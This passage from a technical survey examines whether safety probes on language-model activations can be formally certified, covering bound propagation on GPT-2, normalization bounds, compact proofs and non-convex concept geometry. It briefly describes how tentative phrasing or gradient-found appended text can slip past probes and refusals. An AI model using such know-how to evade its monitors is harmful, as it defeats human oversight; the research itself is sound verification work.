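A probe in a deep layer needs a bound that is still useful after passing through all the earlier layers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who introduced CROWN, attempted such bounds on GPT-2 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They asked whether the token a head attends to most stays the same under every small change to the prompt's embeddings. This is similar in form to a claim about a probe, because the difference between two attention scores must stay below zero.

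Each entry of each embedding can move by up to ε. For heads beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier layers by a linear function with an allowance for error. They keep the products of queries and keys as polynomials, which preserves relations that CROWN loses. They also search for a change that breaks each claim. The share of claims for which they find none is an upper limit on the share that any sound method could certify. The table shows percentages, and the layer numbers start at 0.

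| Model and layer | ε | Intervals | CROWN | New method | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 52.3 | 43.5 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 47.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.001 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 27.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 41.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 83.1 |

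At layer 0, the new method certifies nearly every claim that survives attack. At layer 1, its certified rate is 30 percentage points below the share that survives attack, and CROWN certifies almost nothing. CROWN's higher rate at layer 2 means little, because 4.2% is only 4 of 96 claims, all from a single eight-token sequence. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT-2 small, each eight-token sequence took about 2,700 seconds.

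Interval bounds are tighter than CROWN's here, the reverse of Ataei's result. One likely reason is that the two papers use different interval methods. An attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 products of query and key entries. Zhang and colleagues' interval method combines the weights behind all 64 products before taking a worst case, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Their version of CROWN takes a separate worst case for each product, and these worst cases generally cannot occur together.

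Their test of GPT-2's final output is closer to certifying a probe, because it concerns a few scores that depend on all 12 layers. For 50 prompts, they checked whether the most likely next token stays the same. They certified this for 98% of prompts at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. Attacks failed to change the token for 100%, 96% and 90% of prompts, respectively. Most of the loss at 0.002 comes from a crude bound on the roughly 50,000 tokens outside the top 20. A linear probe has only one score, so it would not require that step, but the results would still depend on how far its scores usually lie from the threshold.

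These radii are much smaller than the distances between words. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a two-layer model, to its nearest neighbour. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one entry, to match ε. The smallest distance is 0.030 and the median is 0.106, so a radius of 0.001 or 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the smallest distance. Every certificate at these radii on BERT-tiny therefore covers only one prompt. Zhang and colleagues give no such distances for GPT-2, and Ataei does not compare radii with word swaps.

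Zhang and colleagues also tried sets built from real text. For BERT-tiny, they drew a region around five paraphrases of equal length, up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual set. At layer 0, they certified 43% to 57% of the claims for one head and 0% to 57% for the other, depending on the paraphrases. So it is possible to usefully bound a first layer's attention scores across rewordings, at least in a very small model.

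### Are the deeper results proofs?

Zhang and colleagues' method does not guarantee sound results beyond layer 0, although they state that all their certified results are sound. The linear function that replaces the earlier layers is inexact, and a proof needs an upper limit on its error over the whole input set. They estimate that limit by multiplying the largest error among 30 sampled points by a safety factor, but the true maximum can exceed this estimate whatever fixed factor they choose.

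An earlier version of the work had this problem. With a safety factor of 1.5, attacks changed two of GPT-2's next-token predictions that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2. Attacks found no failures in 450 checks on the outputs of GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, which is good evidence from testing but not a proof.

They have a guaranteed error limit that needs no sampling. They argue that it preserves soundness because it was larger than their sampled estimate in every setting they compared. This doesn't follow, since the estimate can be smaller than a valid upper limit and still be smaller than the true error. In a four-layer test model, the guaranteed limit was between 75 and about 2,000 times as large as the estimate. They report no certified rates that use this limit. When they carried their sets through the network layer by layer, without the linear shortcut,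 the certified rate at layer 1 of GPT-2 was zero.

Some of the published rates also contradict the attacks. The paper's second kind of claim is that a head keeps at least 20% of its attention on a chosen token. At layer 0 of GPT-2 with ε = 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of 480 such claims, but only 44.8% survived attack. If both figures describe the same claims, at least 195 certificates are false. Zhang and colleagues present similar figures at ε = 0.001 as a strength of their method, explaining that the attacks disrupted attention that the method had certified. But each such attack is a counterexample to the certificate. The discrepancy must come from a programming error or a mismatch between the two measurements, because layer 0 doesn't use the sampled estimate that could otherwise explain it.

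The results for the main kind of claim also contain a smaller contradiction. At the last layer of the four-layer model, the method certified 34 of 40 claims at ε = 0.005, but only 32 survived attack. The paper reports zero unsound results, but that count covers only its checks on final outputs, which include neither case. I therefore treat the rates at layers 1 and 2 as estimates of what a careful method might achieve.

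Numerical solvers stop at an approximate answer, which can fall slightly below the true maximum. This happened in 230 of 60,154 problems in a preliminary run. Ataei's published bounds on GPT-2 include a correction that keeps them valid however inaccurate the solver's answer is.

### Radius, depth, width and context length

The best-measured factor is the radius, ε. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues' certified rate falls from 70.2% to 50.2% and then 9.6% as ε rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and 0.005. Over the same radii, the share that survives attack falls from 72.7% to 54.4% and 24.6%, so much of the decline reflects real changes in the head's behaviour. CROWN's certified rate drops from 43.5% to 0.2%, and looseness accounts for far more of that decline. Without matching attack results, it is hard to tell whether a low certified rate reflects loose bounds or real changes in behaviour.

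Bounds loosen sharply with depth even in tiny models. In the four-layer model, whose activations have only eight entries, layer-by-layer propagation at ε = 0.005 certified 12.5% of claims at the third layer and none at the fourth, although 95% and 80%, respectively, survived attack. The guaranteed error limit rose about tenfold with each extra layer, from 1.15 to 10.7 and then 125. The linear shortcut avoided this collapse, but only with the sampled estimate. On GPT-2 small, apart from the test of final outputs, the evidence on depth goes no further than the third of 12 layers.

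No one has isolated the effect of width. At the same radius, the certified rate at layer 1 drops from 47.9% in GPT-2 small to 13.5% in GPT-2 medium, while slightly more claims survive attack, which suggests that width loosens the bounds considerably. Zhang and colleagues' main table uses half the radius for the medium model, which makes the drop look much smaller. But the models also differ in weights and number of heads, and the method kept a smaller share of the possible directions of change for the larger one. A fixed ε also allows a larger total change in a wider model, because more entries can move.

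Small models trained for the purpose show the same pattern. At layer 0 with ε = 0.05, CROWN certified 12.5% of claims in a model with 8 entries per activation, 5% with 16 and none with 32 or 64. The share of claims that attacks failed to break also fell, from 60% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues' polynomial method certified within about one percentage point of that share at every width, so the extra looseness seems to come from CROWN treating worst cases separately rather than from width itself.

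There is less evidence on context length. Zhang and colleagues used eight-token sequences for their layer-by-layer results on GPT-2. Ataei's median gap at a radius of 1% was 0.098 at the fifth token and 0.135 when results from the ninth and thirteenth tokens were included, which suggests a modest loss of accuracy. Computing time per head grew much faster, from 22 seconds at the fifth token to 115 at the ninth and 382 at the thirteenth, roughly as the cube of the number of tokens. If the trend continued, one head would take about two days at 100 tokens.

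Ataei describes two ways around this. A sparser version of the relaxation would grow only in proportion to the number of tokens, but Ataei has not measured how much accuracy it loses. A simpler certificate handles a million tokens in 1.4 seconds once the ranges of their attention scores are known, but its median gap on GPT-2 was already 0.205 at the smallest radius.

### Training a less sensitive model

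Developers could also train models that are easier to bound. A function has a Lipschitz bound K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. If the activation that a linear probe reads has this bound as a function of the input, and the prompt's score is m below the probe's threshold, then no input within m / (K‖w‖) of the prompt can trigger the probe, where w is the probe's weight vector. This certificate requires no search, but it is useful only if K is small.

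In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with such a limit by restricting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and they also removed layer normalization. Their largest models had 145 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. With K below 10, the model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let K rise to 10²⁶⁴. If m and ‖w‖ were both 1, that bound would certify a radius of 10⁻²⁶⁴.

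The enormous K probably reflects a loose calculation more than a sensitive model. Newhouse and colleagues computed it by combining a separate bound for each component, which in effect assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. They chose this simple calculation for convenience and mention tighter ones, so the model's true K might be much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

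Their training method does not always reduce accuracy. In a small image classifier without attention, it reduced the bound from 7,618.8 to 15.2 at the same accuracy of about 45%, and the new classifier resisted attacks better. For transformers, Ataei suggests, but has not tried, a more targeted approach of penalizing during training the quantity that controls the certificate's error. This would aim to make attention heads easier to bound accurately, without necessarily making them less sensitive.

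### The distance from a frontier model

GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many, and the harm probes in the running example are applied to the last of its 32 layers. The strongest current models are larger still. Other recent work on transformer verifiers uses models no larger than GPT-2. Liu and colleagues, for instance, ran all 1,400 of their verification tasks on ten sentiment classifiers.

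The inputs are even further from practice than the models. Developers test probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, while the heads in Ataei's experiments read at most 22, and at most 13 when the query could move. An attacker can also replace every word, but in BERT-tiny, a radius of 0.001 would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach a typical token's nearest neighbour. In GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues' certified rate had already fallen below 10% at the radius they tested. If GPT-2's embeddings have similar spacing, that radius is about 20 times too small to reach the nearest neighbour.

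## Proving a bound for every prompt at once

A bound on the neighbourhood around one prompt usually becomes too loose to be useful before the neighbourhood is large enough to include a second prompt. We can instead start from facts about the model that hold for every input. Layer normalization gives us one such fact, from which we can derive a bound for all prompts of any length in one line of arithmetic.

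### What normalization guarantees

Suppose a probe reads an activation straight after layer normalization, and ignore the learned gain and bias for the moment. After the division by the standard deviation, the d entries of the vector z have an average square of 1, so their squares add up to d and z has length √d. (Software adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which makes z very slightly shorter.) If the probe's weight vector w has length 1, the score is

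w · z = √d cos θ ≤ √d

where θ is the angle between w and z. The bound is 27.7 for GPT-2 small, with 768 entries per activation, and 64 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 4,096.

Ordinary scores are much smaller. The squared scores along d perpendicular directions add up to d, so if activations spread evenly over all directions, a typical score is about 1. A company might then choose a threshold of 3, which about one activation in 740 would exceed if the scores followed a normal distribution. The normalization bound can't certify that threshold, or any threshold below 27.7 or 64. At width 4,096, a score of 3 means an angle of about 87 degrees between z and w, so the company would have to prove that no prompt tilts the activation more than about three degrees from perpendicular towards the probe.

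For RMSNorm, analyzing the normalization step more closely can't tighten the bound of √d, because the step can output the vector √d w for any w, and this vector has length √d and scores exactly √d. LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, can output this vector only if the entries of w sum to zero. Otherwise the exact maximum is √d times the length of w after subtracting the mean of its entries. For a probe that reads a single entry, this is √(d − 1), which matches the limit that Zhang and colleagues prove for one coordinate. If an attacker can choose any embeddings, these bounds can't be improved, because by the surjectivity theorem every vector can reach the normalization step. A tighter bound has to use facts about how the earlier layers process real tokens.

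The gain γ multiplies each entry of z and the bias β is added afterwards. We can fold both into the probe, writing γ ⊙ w for the entry-by-entry product:

score ≤ √d ‖γ ⊙ w‖ + w · β.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove a simpler bound, that the length of the whole vector is at most √d times the largest gain, plus the length of β. This bound is looser for a particular probe because it applies the largest gain to every entry. They trained small transformers to predict the values of polynomials, and the predictions levelled off at fixed limits when the true values grew beyond the training range. They use the bound to help explain this failure.

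### Adding up the layers

Many probes read the raw residual stream, whose length normalization does not limit directly. Naim and colleagues write it as the embedding plus everything the blocks add. A probe's score splits in the same way:

w · h = w · e + Σ w · a_l + Σ w · m_l

where e is the embedding, and a_l and m_l are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer l. Every term has a finite maximum over all prompts.

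The embedding term is easy to maximize because GPT-2 adds a token vector to a position vector. Its maximum is the highest token score plus the highest position score.

Attention is also manageable, even though a prompt may contain any number of tokens. Let the matrix M turn the normalized vector z_j at position j into what one head adds to the stream, and let p_j be the attention weights. As with attention probes, the weighted average can't exceed its largest item, so

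w · Σ p_j M z_j ≤ max_j w · M z_j ≤ √d ‖Mᵀw‖.

The right-hand side contains neither the prompt's length nor the attention pattern. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026), a paper about reinforcement learning, uses the same averaging argument to limit the size of the vectors inside a model. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) makes the related point that normalization limits the size of the input to attention, however large the residual stream grows.

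In an MLP with ReLUs, neuron k adds a fixed vector v_k multiplied by its activation, ReLU(g_k · z + c_k). This activation is at most √d ‖g_k‖ + c_k, or zero if that is negative. Only neurons with a positive w · v_k can raise the score, so we multiply each one's largest activation by w · v_k and add the results to bound the MLP's contribution. The bound is loose because z would have to point along every one of these neurons' g_k at once to reach it.

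In an invented example, a 12-layer model has 24 contributions to the score from attention and MLPs, ignoring the embedding. Each contribution has a maximum of 30 and a typical spread of 1. Adding these maxima gives a bound of 24 × 30 = 720. If the contributions are independent, their variances add, and the score's typical spread is √24, or about 4.9. The bound is then 147 times the spread, while a threshold three spreads above the average would be about 15.

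For N contributions, each with maximum m and spread s, this ratio is (m/s)√N. It grows with depth because worst cases add up in full while independent variation partly cancels. A model with 32 layers has 64 contributions, which raises the ratio to 240 even if we can bound each contribution just as well.

The sum doesn't give a useful bound for a probe that reads the stream after a final normalization either. The probe's score is √d (w · h) / ‖h‖, so a bound on w · h improves on √d only if it is smaller than the length of the shortest h that any prompt can produce. If the invented model had 768 entries and a spread of 4.9 in every direction, h would typically have length 136, far below the bound of 720.

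Still, a limit that grows by addition is much better than one that grows by multiplication. Without normalization, as in Newhouse and colleagues' models, each layer's limit depends on the previous layer's. If each of 24 steps could double the limit, the final limit would be about 17 million times the first.

### What would tighten the sum

As with bounds near a given prompt, the separate worst cases may not be able to happen together. Suppose one head contributes 30 only when the prompt ends in a question mark, and another contributes 30 only when it ends in a full stop. Adding the two gives 60, but no prompt reaches that total. A bound that tracked the last token would avoid this overestimate.

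We can also use the fact that prompts consist of tokens. The limit √d ‖Mᵀw‖ covers every vector of length √d, but in GPT-2's first layer a head reads only the normalized sum of a token vector and a position vector. There are about 51 million such sums, so a program could score them all, and the highest score would bound the head's contribution on every prompt. From the second layer on, the vectors depend on the whole prompt, and there are too many to score.

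There is some theoretical reason to expect a gain from restricting prompts to tokens. Earlier work had shown that prompts made of arbitrary vectors can make a suitable transformer memorize any finite set of answers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can match every possible set of answers closely enough using token prompts whose length grows only polynomially with the length of the answers.

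But working out exactly what token prompts can do is hard in the worst case. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some prompt of a given length makes a transformer give a chosen answer is NP-complete, even for a single question. Their proof encodes a 3-SAT puzzle in a specially built transformer, so a trained model might be easier to analyze. The same caveat applies to the verification benchmark made from such puzzles.

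The remaining option is to learn what each layer computes. If we knew that a head only copies the previous token, we could replace its worst case over all vectors with a worst case over one token. But we would have to prove that the head does this and account for anything else it does.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a trained network has learned. The transformers' task, Max-of-K, was to read K integers and output the largest. In the main experiments, the inputs were four integers from 0 to 63. These experiments used 151 models, each with one attention head, 32 entries per activation, no MLP and no layer normalization.

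The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the average. Gross and colleagues used this description to devise 102 ways to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the averaging property of attention. For the input 12, 40, 7, 31, it checks simpler inputs that keep 40 as the largest number and 31 as the last, such as 12, 40, 12, 31 and 7, 40, 7, 31. If the model answers 40 on all of these, it must also answer 40 on the original input. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and shows that the accuracy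 is at least 95.3%.

Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowered the proven accuracy to 70.2%. A proof that short can't check every combination of the largest number, the last number and one other, so it has to bound parts of the model separately. Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y is a number from 0 to 63. The score is always 0, but minimizing the parts separately gives −63. Moving the average of one part into the other before minimizing makes both use the same y. Without the trick, the proven accuracy fell to 34.9%.

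These proofs bound average accuracy, which is weaker than certifying every input. A proof of 95.3% accuracy leaves up to 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. The same approach could count the inputs on which a probe's score provably stays under its threshold, but the count would have to include every input to certify that none triggers the probe.

### Why unexplained noise hurts

The attention scores in these models come from a product of four matrices, and nearly all of that product follows one simple pattern in which larger numbers score higher. The rest looks like noise. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, it changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is too small to make a smaller number outscore a larger one.

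Proving that the remainder is harmless without multiplying out all four matrices is harder. The table lists several bounds on the remainder. For each bound, it also shows how far apart two numbers would have to be, by my calculation from the figure of 7, for the pattern to outweigh an error of that size.

| How the remainder is bounded | Bound | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value, from the full product | 1.85 | 0.3 |
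| Differences within rows, after removing more of the pattern | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest stretch of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest stretch of each matrix, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Differences within rows, matrix by matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

A bound of 5.67 is tight enough to distinguish neighbouring numbers in a proof. A bound of 97 is too loose to distinguish numbers less than 14 apart, and a bound of 2,732 is useless because the numbers only go up to 63. In one set of proofs for this model, replacing the tighter row method with its matrix-by-matrix version reduced the proven accuracy from 64% to 29%.

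The looser bounds assume that each matrix's noise lines up with the next one's in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues filled the leftover matrices with random values instead, the errors were about 1.3, so the real noise seems to cancel much as random noise would. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a proof has to either do the full calculation or accept a very loose bound. For large models, this worries me more than the small size of the experiment, because a large model multiplies many more matrices.

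### From toy tasks to language models

Follow-up work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. It turns earlier explanations of these networks and a new one into proofs, and the new one gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof about a ReLU MLP, the kind of layer the Max-of-K models lacked.

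In both cases people still had to work out the explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes using a crosscoder, a network that rewrites the activations at many layers as one shared list of features. The proof compares the model with this simpler description layer by layer. If the description is wrong by at most ε at one layer, then at the next it is wrong by at most

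K ε + t

where K is the most that the layer can enlarge a difference and t is the new error it introduces. If every layer had K = 2 and t = 0.01, an initially exact description could be off by 41 after 12 layers.

When several features act on the same MLP neuron, the proof treats one as dominant and counts the others as error, which adds to t. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total on average. Penalizing the crosscoder for such overlaps raised this to 80% and increased its reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are useful for a single MLP layer, but not for the full model. Even a successful proof of this kind would concern the model's average error on a dataset, so covering every prompt would require adapting it.

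The simpler description may also be wrong in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the difference between parts of GPT-2 and the sparse networks researchers use to interpret them, allowing words in a sentence to be replaced with synonyms. The bounds generally grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase. Retraining one of these sparse networks with verification in mind cut the proven bound on its error by about 90%.

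Ladner and Althoff also suggest a way to link proofs about separate blocks. Each block gets a box of allowed inputs, and a verifier checks that the block's outputs stay inside the next block's box. If every check succeeds, the result holds for the whole model. They have not got this to work on GPT-2, where the box they used at layer 6 was about five times too small. Their boxes cover rewordings of one sentence. To cover every prompt, the first box would have to contain all the token embeddings, and the later boxes would probably have to be much larger.

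After attempts to find provable circuits in trained models failed, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) adopted the approach "we build the object we can verify". A solver can then check, for example, whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a written program on every input in a stated domain. This could help someone design a new model, but it does not certify an existing language model.

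### Transformers as weighted automata

A proposal from October 2026 tries to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite list of states, represented as a vector, and one matrix for each token. To process a string, it multiplies the vector by each token's matrix in turn and outputs a number at the end. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing and simplifying these automata.

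*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a decoder with one attention layer and no MLP, residual connection or normalization. It first rewrites attention as a recurrent network whose state holds the total attention weight and the weighted average of the values so far. A new token with a large weight pulls the average towards its own value.

The final step of the paper's formula mistakenly divides by the total weight a second time. For two tokens that receive equal attention and have values 1 and 3, the running average is correctly 2, but the final step returns 1. Removing that division fixes the error. The last token supplies the query, so the construction also needs that token before it reads the first. Keeping a separate running state for every possible last token solves this, but requires about 50,000 states for GPT-2's vocabulary.

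The next step turns the recurrent network into an automaton. Agarwal and colleagues make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the network's output on the two joined together. An automaton with r states can reproduce the network exactly when this table has rank r. In practice, they limit beginnings and endings to θ tokens each and approximate the table by one of low rank. They prove that the automaton's error on strings of up to θ tokens is at most proportional to the error in the approximated table.

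The length limit is necessary because some heads compute functions that no finite automaton can match exactly on strings of every length. One example is a head that attends equally to all tokens and outputs the fraction that are "a". If a string's first i tokens are one "a" followed by i − 1 copies of "b", and its last j tokens are all "b", the output is 1/(i + j). A table of these fractions has full rank at any size, so no finite automaton can compute even this simple average exactly without a length limit.

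Building the automaton also takes more computation than the check it is meant to replace. For GPT-2's vocabulary and θ = 2, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Filling it requires the model's output on every string of up to four tokens, while the guarantee covers only strings of up to two, which could be checked directly by running the model on them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with θ, and they have not tried the method on a real transformer.

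A verifier that can only submit strings to a model and look at the results must, in the worst case, try every string, because any string it skips might be the one that breaks the claim. The number of strings grows exponentially with length. This argument applies only to verifiers that treat the model as a black box, and a verifier that reads the weights can do better. The √d bound needs no queries at all, and the 95.3% proof for Max-of-K needed a tiny fraction of the brute-force work.

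Some of these questions can't always be answered, even with access to the weights. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that for one broad class of transformers, no algorithm can always decide whether the model accepts at least one input when inputs can be any length. Limiting the length makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take enormous computation. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies transformers in which each head attends to a single position, and proves that deciding whether two of them accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of their description. The proof relies on transformers that encode very large counters, and the paper suggests looking for kinds of transformer that can't do this and may be easier to verify.

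## When a concept does not form a convex region

Verifiers usually enclose a model's activations in convex sets, and the simplest flagged region, a half-space, is also convex. But the activations that express a concept may curve around unrelated activations, and a valid certificate can then miss most of what it was meant to cover. The reachable set, meaning the activations that inputs can produce, can also curve around the flagged region, but this can only stop a verifier from proving a true claim.

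Strictly speaking, neither set is ever convex. A finite list of prompts produces a finite list of activations, which leaves out almost every point on the segment between any two of them. These gaps matter only when they contain something important.

### When the concept curves

Suppose an activation has two entries, every activation that expresses the concept lies on a circle of radius 2 around the origin, and every harmless activation lies within 0.5 of the origin. Any convex flagged region that contains the whole circle also contains the disc inside it, because the segments between points on the circle fill the disc. The region therefore includes every harmless activation too.

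A linear probe can avoid these false alarms by flagging only part of the circle. For example, the probe h₁ ≥ 1 flags the points within 60 degrees of the positive h₁ axis, which make up a third of the circle. A verifier could then correctly prove that no input in X reaches h₁ ≥ 1, even though some input in X produces (−2, 0), which is on the circle. The certificate would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the other two thirds of the concept.

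Whether the company notices depends on its training examples. If the concept examples are spread evenly around the circle, they average to the origin. If the harmless examples do too, a probe built from the difference of the two averages has w = 0 and detects nothing, which is hard to overlook. But if all the concept examples come from the right-hand third, the probe separates them perfectly from the harmless ones, and testing it on more examples from the same source would not reveal the problem.

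Once the company knows about the circle, it can flag a union of half-spaces. Eight half-spaces, facing evenly spaced directions with a threshold of 1.84, cover the whole circle and exclude the harmless points. Each covers the points on the circle within about 23 degrees of the direction it faces, slightly more than the 22.5 degrees needed. The verifier must then solve eight maximizations instead of one.

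Three half-spaces with a threshold of 1 would also be enough in this example. Using eight is worth the extra work if harmless activations can lie further from the origin. At a distance of 1.5, some would fall inside one of the three half-spaces, but none would fall inside any of the eight.

### When the reachable set curves

Now let the circle be the reachable set, and let the flagged region be the disc of radius 0.5 around the origin. No reachable activation is flagged, so the claim is true. But every convex set that contains the circle also contains the disc, so no single convex over-approximation can prove the claim.

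Splitting the circle into three 120-degree arcs solves this. The smallest convex set containing each arc is the region between the arc and the straight line joining its ends. That line passes 1 unit from the origin, so all three sets avoid the flagged disc. Two half-circles would not work, because the line joining their ends passes through the origin.

The pieces must also suit the shapes the verifier uses. If it encloses each piece in an axis-aligned box, the box around the arc from 60 to 180 degrees contains the origin. Four arcs of 90 degrees work if they are centred on the axes, since each box then stays at least 1.41 from the origin. If they are centred on the diagonals, every box has a corner at the origin and the proof fails. A verifier also splits inputs or neurons, as in branch and bound, and may not identify which inputs lead to which arc.

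Even if the reachable set is curved, filling the gaps between reachable activations can't raise a linear probe's maximum score, because a linear score is highest at one of the ends of any segment. The same is true of a union of half-spaces, because the verifier handles each one separately. A bound on a linear probe can still be loose, but only if the over-approximation extends beyond the smallest convex set around the reachable activations.

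Verification therefore takes extra queries when either set is known to be non-convex. If people don't know that a concept's region is non-convex, verification is no harder, but the certificate may leave out much of the concept.

### The cost in more dimensions

The number of half-spaces needed to cover a curved concept can grow quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose the concept fills the surface of a sphere of radius 2, and each half-space again has a threshold of 1.84. Each half-space covers a small cap of the surface, so the number needed is at least the surface's area divided by the cap's area. This lower bound is 25 in three dimensions, about 215 in five and about 33,000 in ten. The true numbers are higher because round caps have to overlap to cover a sphere.

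Most of these queries are needed because the threshold is high. If harmless activations stay within 0.5 of the origin, 20 half-spaces are enough in ten dimensions, with two facing in opposite directions along each axis. Every point on the sphere has at least one coordinate of size 2/√10 (about 0.63) or more, so half-spaces with a threshold of 0.6 cover the whole sphere. This arrangement stops working at 16 dimensions, where that minimum falls to 0.5. The number of queries therefore depends on both how close harmless activations come to the concept and how many dimensions the concept occupies.

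### Circles and cones in language models

The best-known curved concepts are days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for concepts that need more than one dimension. They grouped features that point in similar directions, then checked whether each group split into simpler parts that vary independently or never occur together. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. By changing activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also showed that these models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

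Values arranged in a circle can each still form a convex region. A half-space can separate Monday from the other six days, just as a straight cut can remove one corner of a heptagon. The difficulty in the two-dimensional example would arise only if a probe were meant to detect any day of the week and unrelated activations lay inside the ring. Even then, a linear probe could detect the whole ring if the day activations shared a component in a third direction that the unrelated ones lacked.

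Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday ring is continuous. Earlier work had fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days. Gupta et al. moved an early-layer activation along that curve, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large in between, so the model behaved as if it were switching between seven states.

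They also looked for text that would put activations between the days. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved it towards the centre of the ring instead. When both days were equally likely, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day. If a safety concept behaved like this, the eight half-spaces with a high threshold would miss prompts that express it tentatively.

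The gaps between the days are a reason for a verifier to split the inputs by weekday. A single convex over-approximation would include the points in these gaps, which ordinary text does not seem to produce. The rest of the model is also especially sensitive to small changes at these points, so including them would probably loosen the bounds in later layers. But a sample of web text can't rule out an unusual prompt whose activations land between two days.

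The seven clusters are also less useful than they look for drawing a flagged region. In 32,799 excerpts that ended with a weekday, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shift by replacing the final word of each excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracting the average of the seven activations. The spread then fell to 0.23 radii and the clusters separated.

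These clusters move with the text, whereas a flagged region normally stays in one place in activation space. To use them, a verifier would have to bound the difference between an activation and the average of its seven variants, which means analysing seven copies of the model together. The averaging also requires a list of one-word alternatives, which harmful intent doesn't have.

Refusal seems to need several dimensions, but the evidence does not show that it is non-convex. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations, and answer harmful ones when removed. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Each cone contains every combination, with non-negative weights, of a few perpendicular directions.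 Adding two such combinations gives another, so the cone is convex.

A single linear probe can respond to every direction in such a cone. If w is the unit vector along the sum of the five basis directions, every unit vector in the cone scores between 0.45 and 1. The probe would therefore detect some forms of refusal less than half as strongly as others. A probe aligned with just one basis direction could miss the other four.

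This matters in practice because these directions can work separately. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions where removing one barely changed how strongly the activations expressed another. They then searched for text to append to harmful requests that would suppress one of these directions. The resulting prompts got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so text alone can suppress such a direction. But the search relied on the model's gradients and activations, which an outside attacker would not have.

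### Comparing shapes directly

In *MaxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating a concept, across six concepts and four models. They sampled points from the shape each method proposed, moved the model's activations towards those points, and had another model judge the resulting text. A method scored well if the text was fluent, followed the instructions, mentioned the concept and covered its full variety. For animals, a method that produced text about only mammals would lose points.

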